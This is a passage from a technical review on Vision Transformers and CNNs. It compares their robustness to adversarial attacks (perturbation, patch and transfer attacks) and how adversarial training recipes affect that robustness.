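In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) used much larger ℓ∞ budgets of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet. They tested ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset. They attacked each model on 1,000 images that it classified correctly. APGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack both reduced every model's accuracy on these images to 0%, and PGD reduced it to at most 1.8%.

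Testing with FGSM alone would have made a CNN look the most robust. On ImageNet, the largest BiT, which is a CNN, kept 60.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 23.1% for ViT-B/16 and 11.8% for ResNet-50.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies often compared a ViT with 86 million parameters with a ResNet-50 with 25 million. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K, and the two models reached almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S). Under AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8% at a perturbation radius of 0.001. Both scored 0% at 4/255.

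### The effect of ordinary training

The four-point gap at 0.001 may not come from the architecture either, because Bai and colleagues used different optimisers for the two models and heavy augmentation only for DeiT-S. Shao and colleagues chose models that their developers had tuned separately, because a single recipe could favour one architecture. Their comparison can reasonably show which available model is harder to attack, but it cannot isolate the effect of attention because the models also differ in data, size and training.

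Shao and colleagues' own results show how much training matters. They tested three models with essentially the same ViT-B/16 architecture under AutoAttack at 0.001:

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K with heavy augmentation (DeiT-B) | 20.4% |
| Pre-training on 14 million images | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-1K with sharpness-aware minimisation | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. The 39-point range is wider than the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet in the earlier table. Extra data alone does not explain the range, since the model with the highest score had no additional pre-training. Two CNNs pre-trained on about 100 million and 940 million images scored 6.5% and 8.1%, lower than the 13.2% scored by the ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

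### Frequency and global attention

One proposed reason for the small-budget advantage is that ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns. In an image, low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, and high frequencies are fine detail such as sharp edges and pixel-level texture. Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations, kept only some of their frequencies, and added the result to the image. At ℓ∞ 0.01, before filtering, robust accuracy was:

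| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet layers first | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The plain ViT withstood high-frequency changes much better than the other models but was the weakest against low-frequency ones. Adding ResNet layers in front of it produced a pattern like ConvNeXt's. The low-pass filter kept only about 2% of the frequency components and the high-pass filter about 73%, so the results are better for comparing models than for comparing frequency bands. The filtering came after the attack, so an attacker who optimised a perturbation within the low frequencies could probably do more damage.

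Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar difference on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. They removed high frequencies from both clean and attacked images, then gradually restored them. With only low frequencies present, CNNs were about equally accurate on the two sets, while ViTs were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images. Attacks on ViTs therefore seem to use lower frequencies than attacks on CNNs. With all frequencies restored, both types of model had 0% accuracy on the attacked images.

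A related weakness involves phase, which determines the position of each wave pattern that makes up an image. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that subtle phase changes reduce the accuracy of ViT, DeiT and Swin more sharply than that of ResNet.

Another proposed reason is global attention, which combines information from the whole image and might dilute small local changes. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that a 20-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ 0.003 barely changed the attention maps of DeiT-S. Swin's low score under AutoAttack also fits this account, since Swin's attention covers only local windows.

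Shao and colleagues found more support in T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its main Transformer blocks. A version with ten more of these blocks scored 20.8% under AutoAttack at 0.001, compared with 12.9% for the smaller version, but it also had almost three times as many parameters. Among plain ViTs, the eight-block ViT-S/16 beat the 12-block ViT-B/16, so adding attention layers does not always help.

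### Transfer between ViTs and CNNs

Although white-box attacks defeat both architectures, an adversarial example for one often fails on the other. Mahmood and colleagues computed examples on a source model and tested them on a target, using 1,000 images that both classified correctly. The table gives the share that the target misclassified, for the best of FGSM, PGD and a version of FGSM with several steps and momentum. The budgets are again ℓ∞ 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 for ImageNet:

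| Source | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Smaller ResNet | 13.9% | 44.0% |
| Smaller ResNet | ViT-B/16 | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | BiT-50 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | ViT-B/16 | 10.9% | 9.8% |

The smaller ResNet is ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the ViT–CNN pairs shown here, adversarial examples transferred better from the ViT to the CNN than the reverse. Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with FGSM on ImageNet. They suggest that high-frequency perturbations are more specific to one model, so attacks on ViTs transfer more easily because they depend less on such perturbations. But this would not explain Mahmood and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, where examples transferred better from ordinary ResNets to ViTs.

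Adversarial examples can also transfer poorly between models of the same architecture family. On ImageNet, 24.9% of examples made on the small BiT fooled the large one. Examples made on a ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel inputs fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time, while about 90% transferred between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 at the same resolution.

Low transfer suggests a simple defence, which is to choose a ViT or a BiT at random for each image. Mahmood and colleagues showed that a white-box attacker can defeat it by attacking both models at once:

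$$x^{(t+1)}=x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(a_C\nabla_xL_C+a_V\,\phi\odot\nabla_xL_V\big)$$

L_C and L_V are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, weighted by a_C and a_V. The map φ gives more weight to pixels that receive more of the ViT's attention, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. This attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet.

The pair of models did better against black-box attackers. It raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet when the attacker could make 10,000 queries per image. Part of this gain may come from choosing the model at random, which gives the attacker inconsistent answers to similar queries.

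### Attacks on a few patches

The attacks so far change the whole image slightly. An attacker who can instead change a small area without limit often finds ViTs easier to fool than CNNs. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe on ImageNet. They then replaced one or more 16 by 16 patches, aligned with the ViT's grid, and optimised them for 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of initially correct images that the attack changed to a wrong label:

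| Patches attacked | Share of image | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100% | 87.2% |

Ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, instead harmed ResNet-50 more than DeiT-S. When it covered 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

Attention can explain both results. If all 197 softmax scores are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. If an attacker raises one patch's score by 8, its share rises to about 94%, because e⁸ is almost 3,000. When this happens for every query, every token gets most of its new information in that block from that patch. Ordinary corruption doesn't optimise a patch's score, so the model can give the corrupted patch little weight.

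Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax. In the example above, T = 2 cuts the attacked patch's share from 94% to about 22%. Adding the temperature made ViTs more robust to patch attacks with little loss of clean accuracy. Results for two other architectures also support the explanation. Swin, where one patch cannot affect the whole image in a single block, and MLP-Mixer, which divides the image into patches but has no attention, were both about as robust as the CNNs.

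The attack's success also depends on whether the patch lines up with the model's input patches. Placing it at a random position, where it usually covers only parts of several input patches, reduced the success rate on DeiT-S from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than on ResNet-50.

Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu and colleagues, finds the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth block, then changes it to raise both the classification loss and the attention it receives. On 2,500 ImageNet images, an unlimited attack on one patch reduced robust accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50, even without the attention term in the loss. Choosing the patch at random still reduced DeiT-S to 7.4%, so selecting it by attention added little.

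They also varied how widely the attack spread its changes. Here it could change 0.5% of the pixels, almost exactly the area of one patch:

| Patches sharing the changed pixels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| All 196 | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Concentrated changes harmed the ViT more than the CNN, and scattered changes did the reverse. The strength of the change also affected which model was harmed more. With a single patch and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, DeiT-S scored 66.8% and the CNN 51.2%, but at 128/255 DeiT-S fell to 14.5% and the CNN to 24.6%.

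At a limit of 8/255, Fu and colleagues found DeiT-Ti, a smaller DeiT, more robust than ResNet-18, but Gu and colleagues found it less robust. Gu and colleagues' one-patch attack fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. They had trained the ResNet with DeiT's recipe, while Fu and colleagues used the standard ResNet. This difference may explain the disagreement, but the studies also chose patches and counted errors differently.

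Bai and colleagues showed that the training recipe can have a large effect on robustness. Their attack pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. Training the ResNet with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

Newer ViTs remain vulnerable to adversarial patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) applied patch attacks from CNN research to four ViTs that detect whether an image contains a person. Attack success rates ranged from 40.0% to almost 100%. All four models were base-sized and used 16-pixel input patches, so pre-training probably accounts for much of the variation. Even DINOv3, a recent model pre-trained without labels, failed on 65.2% of attacked images.

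### More data and larger models

Larger models trained in the ordinary way resist some kinds of altered images better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their tests included random changes, geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. On average, ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point lower rate.

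These figures come from separate fits, and models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so adding the two effects would count some of the same improvement twice. The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, a ViT pre-trained without labels on a curated dataset, with an attack success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close.

None of these tests used gradients or a small perturbation budget, and under PGD the advantage of DINOv2 disappears. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked three sizes of DINOv2 with 50-step PGD at ℓ∞ 3/255. The task was to retrieve photographs of the same Oxford landmark, scored by mean average precision, which is high when correct matches rank near the top:

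| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 21 million | 84.5% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 million | 88.2% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| ViT-L/14 | 300 million | 88.9% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

The attack pushed each perturbed image's features away from the original's, without using labels. The smallest model's classification accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, also fell from 94.9% to 0.0% under PGD at the same budget. Increasing the number of parameters fourteenfold improved retrieval on clean images by more than four points but gave no measurable protection against PGD.

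## Experiments on the training recipe for Vision Transformers

Ordinary training does little to protect ViTs from adversarial attacks, so researchers turned to adversarial training. The first results were disappointing, and much of the problem was the training recipe, which includes the starting weights, optimiser, augmentation and schedule. On ImageNet, changing only the recipe has raised a model's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

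### Early attempts and training collapse

Mahmood and colleagues report one of the first attempts in the supplemental material to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. They used friendly adversarial training, a form of PGD training that stops the attack soon after the model misclassifies the image. A setting called τ fixes how many more steps the attack takes after that point. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 0.031, with robust accuracy under APGD:

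| τ | ViT-L/16 clean | ViT-L/16 robust | ResNet-164 clean | ResNet-164 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 19.6% | 88.0% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 21.8% | 86.4% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 33.6% | 79.9% | 44.5% |

At each τ, the ViT has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the ResNet, which could reflect a different trade-off between the two. But the ResNet at τ = 2 beats the ViT at τ = 10 on both measures, even though the ViT had the advantage of pre-training on 14 million images.

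Bai and colleagues had more trouble on ImageNet. They trained DeiT-S for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) at ℓ∞ 4/255, using one-step attacks to save computation. They kept DeiT's usual optimiser, AdamW, and three heavy augmentations: RandAugment, which applies random distortions; MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Training collapsed, and the model scored about 4% under five-step PGD, while a ResNet-50 trained with the usual CNN recipe scored 38.7%.

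Bai and colleagues concluded that heavily augmented images became too hard to learn from when an attack also altered them. They therefore increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion strength from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached an accuracy of about 44% under five-step PGD, 35.5% under AutoAttack and 66.5% on clean images.

They also trained DeiT-S with the CNN recipe, which uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and no heavy augmentation. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell to 59.9%, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. Because this experiment changed both the optimiser and the augmentation, it does not show which change caused the drop. On ResNet-50, the ViT recipe's AdamW optimiser made training collapse, and its heavy augmentation made training unstable.

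Heavy augmentation does not always cause training to collapse. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with full augmentation from the first epoch and reached 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect that their learning-rate warm-up prevented a collapse. They raised the learning rate gradually from a low value over ten epochs, while Bai and colleagues did so over five. Neither group tested this explanation by changing only the warm-up.

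### Gradient clipping

Mo and colleagues found another cause of failure when they trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at ℓ∞ 8/255. At the very beginning of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights became extremely large. They solved this with gradient clipping, which limits the length of the gradient g to 1 before each update:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

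A gradient of length 50 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, while a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Model | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | Imagenette, no clipping | Imagenette, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.0% | 48.3% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| DeiT-S | 10.0% | 47.3% | 10.0% | 60.2% |
| Swin-B | 44.9% | 45.3% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

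Without clipping, ViT-B and DeiT-S also had only 10% clean accuracy, which is no better than guessing because both datasets have ten classes. Swin-B trained successfully with or without clipping, and clipping made almost no difference to CNNs.

These experiments used SGD, whose updates grow in proportion to the gradient. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient size, which limits the effect of a sudden jump in the gradient. Clipping may matter less with AdamW, though Mo and colleagues did not report that comparison.

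### Recipes that start from random weights

Debenedetti and colleagues asked whether adversarial training needs heavy augmentation at all, rather than introducing it gradually. To find a recipe, they did 32 training runs on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Most of the runs used XCiT-N12, an XCiT with only 3 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 with APGD on cross-entropy, which is faster than the full AutoAttack.

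One change was ε warm-up, which increases the perturbation budget linearly from zero to its full value during training. On the 100-class subset, a 20-epoch warm-up raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9% and clean accuracy from 48.5% to 56.1%. Extending the warm-up to 30 epochs made little difference.

They then tried all 16 combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image. Every run also used light augmentation, consisting of random crops, flips and small colour changes. Some of the results were:

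| Heavy augmentation added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Random Erasing | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| MixUp | 61.0% | 38.6% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 62.0% | 38.2% |
| RandAugment | 65.3% | 37.6% |
| All four | 56.6% | 35.4% |

No combination gave higher robust accuracy than light augmentation alone. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations already regularise the model, so heavy augmentation makes the task harder without much benefit.

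With less augmentation, the model may need another form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. A weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual setting for XCiT, gave the highest robust accuracy of the seven values tested, at 42.0%. The other six gave between 38.7% and 40.9%.

Debenedetti and colleagues then applied the changes one at a time to the larger XCiT-S12 on all of ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

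| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Add ten-epoch ε warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| Use only light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
| Raise weight decay to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

Reducing the augmentation had by far the largest effect and barely changed clean accuracy. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes. For instance, the experiment did not test larger weight decay with heavy augmentation, so the three points that larger weight decay added may not appear in other recipes.

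In ordinary training, the usual recipe gave XCiT-S12 a clean accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 79.0% for light augmentation and large weight decay. A recipe's performance in ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to its performance in adversarial training.

The benefit of the new recipe varied widely between architectures. DeiT-S's accuracy under AutoAttack improved from 32.7% to 37.9%. The small ConvNeXt-T collapsed to 0.08% with the usual recipe but reached 44.4% with the new one. PoolFormer-M12, a ViT-like model that uses pooling in place of attention, improved only from 34.1% to 34.7%. Its training collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5, so the 34.7% result used the usual 0.05.

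Debenedetti and colleagues compared their 37.9% for DeiT-S with the 35.5% that Bai and colleagues had reported. But the 35.5% was measured on all 50,000 validation images, and the 37.9% on RobustBench's sample of 5,000. On those 5,000 images, the model from Bai and colleagues scores 36.6%, which reduces the gap from 2.4 points to 1.3.

### Starting from an ordinarily trained model

Clean pre-training means training a model on unaltered images before adversarial training. The pre-trained model has almost no robustness, but it can be a better starting point than random weights. Mo and colleagues found that clean pre-training raised the final robust accuracy of ViTs by about 16 points on average.

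On CIFAR-10, the ViT-B trained from random weights was underfitting, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. With pre-training, it fit the training images better and its test robustness rose.

ImageNet-1K is much larger than CIFAR-10, so the gain could come from the extra data as well as the better starting weights. But pre-training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K gave no further improvement and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Imagenette's images come from ImageNet, so Mo and colleagues used a version whose test images did not overlap with the pre-training data.

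Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, removed the extra data from the comparison. They used ImageNet-1K for both stages, so the pre-trained and randomly initialised models learned from the same images. The first row of the table shows models trained from random weights for 50 epochs with only random crops, and each later row adds one change. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255:

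| Recipe | ViT-S clean | ViT-S robust | ConvNeXt-T clean | ConvNeXt-T robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random crops | 61.5% | 31.8% | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Add clean pre-training | 66.8% | 39.1% | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 65.2% | 39.2% | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 72.4% | 48.6% |

Clean pre-training raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by 7.3 points without any new images, but it also added a lot of training. The pre-trained weights came from DeiT-S, whose standard recipe takes 300 epochs, or 300 forward and backward passes per image. Fifty epochs of adversarial training with two-step attacks take only 150. Some of the gain might therefore come from the additional training, although anyone who downloads a pre-trained model doesn't have to repeat it.

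Training from random weights can also do better than the starting figure of 31.8%. DeiT-S, which has the same architecture as ViT-S, reached 37.9% with the recipe from Debenedetti and colleagues. They trained for 110 epochs with one-step attacks, for a total of 220 passes per image. So a better and longer recipe can provide much of the gain that came from pre-training in the comparison by Singh and colleagues.

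More pre-training data did not help on ImageNet either. Singh and colleagues started ViT-B from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 50.0% when starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-1K.

### Why pre-training makes heavy augmentation usable

A randomly initialised network has no useful features, and in adversarial training it must learn to recognise objects from images that an attack has altered to mislead it. Heavy augmentation makes this harder. MixUp, for example, might blend 70% of a dog image with 30% of a car image and split the label in the same proportions. The attack then perturbs the blend to raise the loss further. If the early features are weak, a small perturbation can hide most of what they detect, leaving the network little to learn from.

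A pre-trained network can already recognise the objects. In most of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, it had also learned from heavily augmented images during ordinary training. Adversarial training can therefore start from a low loss on clean images and mainly has to make the existing features harder to disturb. Singh and colleagues argue that the low clean loss helps most early in adversarial training, when the runs by Bai and colleagues and by Mo and colleagues had trouble.

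The results for ConvNeXt-T support this explanation. Training from random weights with heavy augmentation failed for both Singh et al. and Debenedetti et al. After clean pre-training, the same kind of augmentation raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points.

ViT-S gained only 0.1 points from heavy augmentation, which is too small to distinguish from chance on 5,000 images. Singh and colleagues argue that ViTs need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation, and ViT-S gained 4.8 points when they extended training to 300 epochs. But they did not train it for 300 epochs with random crops alone, so the augmentation may not have been necessary for this gain.

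A large model trained on a long schedule does not need pre-training. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained ViT-B on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs, using two-step PGD and heavy augmentation. The model reached 53.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer schedule helped by allowing a gentler learning-rate warm-up. Their pre-trained ViT-B reached 50.0% after 50 epochs.

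Rebuffi and colleagues also tried training on clean and adversarial images together. When the ViT used the same weights for both, it lost all its robustness. They gave it two class tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other weights. This added only 768 parameters to a model with 86 million. The model reached 83.6% clean accuracy with the clean token and 49.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255 with the adversarial token. The user has to choose a token before classifying an image, so no single setting achieves both figures. A weighted average of the two tokens gives results in between.

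### Where the studies disagree

The main recipes differ in many ways at once. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and all the ImageNet figures are for RobustBench's 5,000 images:

| Study | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Start | Optimiser | Augmentation | Epochs | Attack steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | Random | AdamW | Heavy, introduced gradually | 100 | 1 | 36.6% |
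| Debenedetti and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | Random | AdamW | Light | 110 | 1 | 37.9% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | XCiT-S12 | Random | AdamW | Light | 110 | 1 | 41.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-S | Pre-trained | AdamW | Heavy | 300 | 2 | 44.0% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B | Random | AdamW | Heavy | 300 | 2 | 53.5% |
| Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B | Pre-trained | SGD | CutMix and MixUp | 40 | 10 | 49.1% |
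| Mo and colleagues | Imagenette, 8/255 | ViT-B | Pre-trained | SGD | CutMix and MixUp | 40 | 10 | 67.0% |

Studies disagree about heavy augmentation mostly because they initialise models differently. Heavy augmentation harmed small models that started from random weights but did little or no harm after clean pre-training. Even with pre-training, the benefit depends on the architecture. Singh and colleagues compared three levels of augmentation on models with a convolutional stem, all pre-trained and then adversarially trained for 50 epochs. ViT-S scored 44.3% with random crops, 43.6% with the light augmentation from Debenedetti and colleagues, and 44.0% with heavy augmentation. ConvNeXt-T scored 42.2%, 45.3% and 47.5% at the same three levels.

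The type of augmentation also matters. Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp made a pre-trained ViT-B more robust on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment made it less robust. RandAugment was also worse than MixUp in experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, so its disadvantage does not seem to depend on pre-training.

A weight decay of 0.5 worked best for Debenedetti and colleagues, but Singh and colleagues found that raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 44.0% to 37.2% for a pre-trained ViT-S with a convolutional stem, and from 47.5% to 27.5% for a similar ConvNeXt-T. Both models were trained with heavy augmentation, so they probably needed less regularisation from weight decay.

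Starting from pre-trained weights may be another reason. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs had about 46,000 updates with an average learning rate of roughly 0.0005. This shrinkage alone would leave about 32% of each starting weight with λ = 0.05, and about 0.001% with λ = 0.5. Gradient updates also change the weights, so these figures do not measure how much the network forgets, but they suggest that strong weight decay could erase much of what pre-training provided. A randomly initialised model has no pre-training to lose. Neither study varied the initialisation and the weight decay separately.

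**Training length.** Mo and colleagues found that training ViT-B or Swin-B for 80 epochs instead of 40 did not help and could reduce robustness. Singh and colleagues gained 4.8 points by training ViT-S for 300 epochs instead of 50. Dataset size is a likely reason for the difference, since ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and a model can overfit a small dataset sooner. Augmentation may also matter, because Mo and colleagues used only random crops and flips in this test.

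**Optimiser.** Bai and colleagues argued that AdamW suits ViTs because the gradients in attention layers vary greatly in size, and AdamW keeps the updates more even. But Mo and colleagues obtained better results with SGD in most of their tests. They compared two learning-rate schedules, a cyclic one and a piecewise one that drops the rate sharply near the end of training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

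| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.2% | 45.2% | 66.8% | 72.4% |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.8% | 10.0% | 59.4% | 10.0% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.9% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.1% | 46.9% | 67.0% | 74.6% |

AdamW combined with sudden drops in the learning rate made Swin-B fail completely. With the cyclic schedule, the optimisers' results were much closer. AdamW was 0.2 points ahead for ViT-B on Imagenette, a difference of one image in the 500-image test set.

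SGD may have worked for Mo and colleagues because their models were pre-trained, unlike those of Bai and colleagues. But the datasets also differed, and Bai and colleagues removed heavy augmentation when they switched to SGD. Mo and colleagues used one initial learning rate and one weight decay for each optimiser, so better tuning might change how the optimisers rank. Their results support SGD for short training on small datasets, but not for training on ImageNet from random weights.

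### Fine-tuning on a new task

In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the model had already been pre-trained on the classes it had to recognise. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which a model must learn new classes and become robust at the same time. They fine-tuned six models that had standard, non-robust pre-training on five small datasets, including photographs of aircraft, cars and birds.

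Training with the full perturbation budget from the start often failed. At ℓ∞ 4/255, a pre-trained ViT-B reached only 6.4% clean accuracy on the 100-class aircraft dataset. Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial training delayed learning of the new task. Validation accuracy began to rise in the first epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, but in one set of adversarial runs at 4/255 it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256 (varied objects), around epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Runs with longer delays tended to end with lower clean accuracy.

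Their solution, Epsilon-Scheduling, begins with ordinary fine-tuning and then raises the budget gradually. At epoch t, the budget is a fraction α(t) of its final value:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37 in a 50-epoch run, so the model trains on only clean images for the first 12 epochs and uses the full perturbation budget for the last 13. Setting T₁ to zero gives the simpler ε warm-up used by Debenedetti and colleagues.

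The table compares a fixed budget with the schedule for ViT-B, trained and tested at ℓ∞ 4/255. Robust accuracy is under ten-step APGD:

| Dataset | Fixed, clean | Fixed, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% | 2.8% | 58.6% | 13.2% |
| Cars | 12.7% | 4.9% | 73.4% | 19.1% |
| Birds | 42.8% | 15.1% | 73.4% | 23.6% |
| Dogs | 56.4% | 20.0% | 70.7% | 15.7% |
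| Caltech256 | 68.1% | 41.6% | 78.7% | 41.7% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy on every dataset, but it lowered robust accuracy on dogs and left it almost unchanged on Caltech256. It helped most where the fixed budget had failed. One of the largest gains was on cars for a ViT from CLIP, which was pre-trained on images and their captions. Its clean accuracy rose from 4.9% to 86.7% and its robust accuracy from 3.0% to 58.6%. AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies than this short APGD attack.

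When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean images to the full perturbation budget, validation accuracy dropped sharply and usually did not recover. Raising the budget steadily over all 50 epochs worked almost as well as the full schedule.

They also introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to the target. The schedule raised ViT-B's expected robustness on dogs from 36.9% to 41.6%, even though its robust accuracy at the target budget fell. The average treats every budget as equally likely, but an attacker who can use the full 4/255 has no reason to use less, so robust accuracy at the target budget remains the better measure of worst-case performance.

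Mo and colleagues, by contrast, successfully adapted pre-trained ViTs to CIFAR-10 with a fixed budget of 8/255. The difficulty of the dataset may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes with thousands of images each, while the aircraft dataset has 100 similar classes and far fewer images. Mo and colleagues also found that weakening the attack early in training, by masking parts of the perturbation or its gradient, usually improved robustness further.

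When the pre-trained model is already robust, a fixed budget works much better than the schedule. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained ViT, Ngnawé and colleagues reached 43.3% robust accuracy on aircraft at 4/255 with a fixed budget and 34.8% with the schedule. The schedule's initial epochs on clean images may erase some of the model's existing robustness.

Singh and colleagues took a ViT-S with a convolutional stem, already adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and trained it for 25 more epochs at 8/255. It reached 28.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. An XCiT-S that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 from random weights reached 25.0%, although the different architectures may account for part of this gap.

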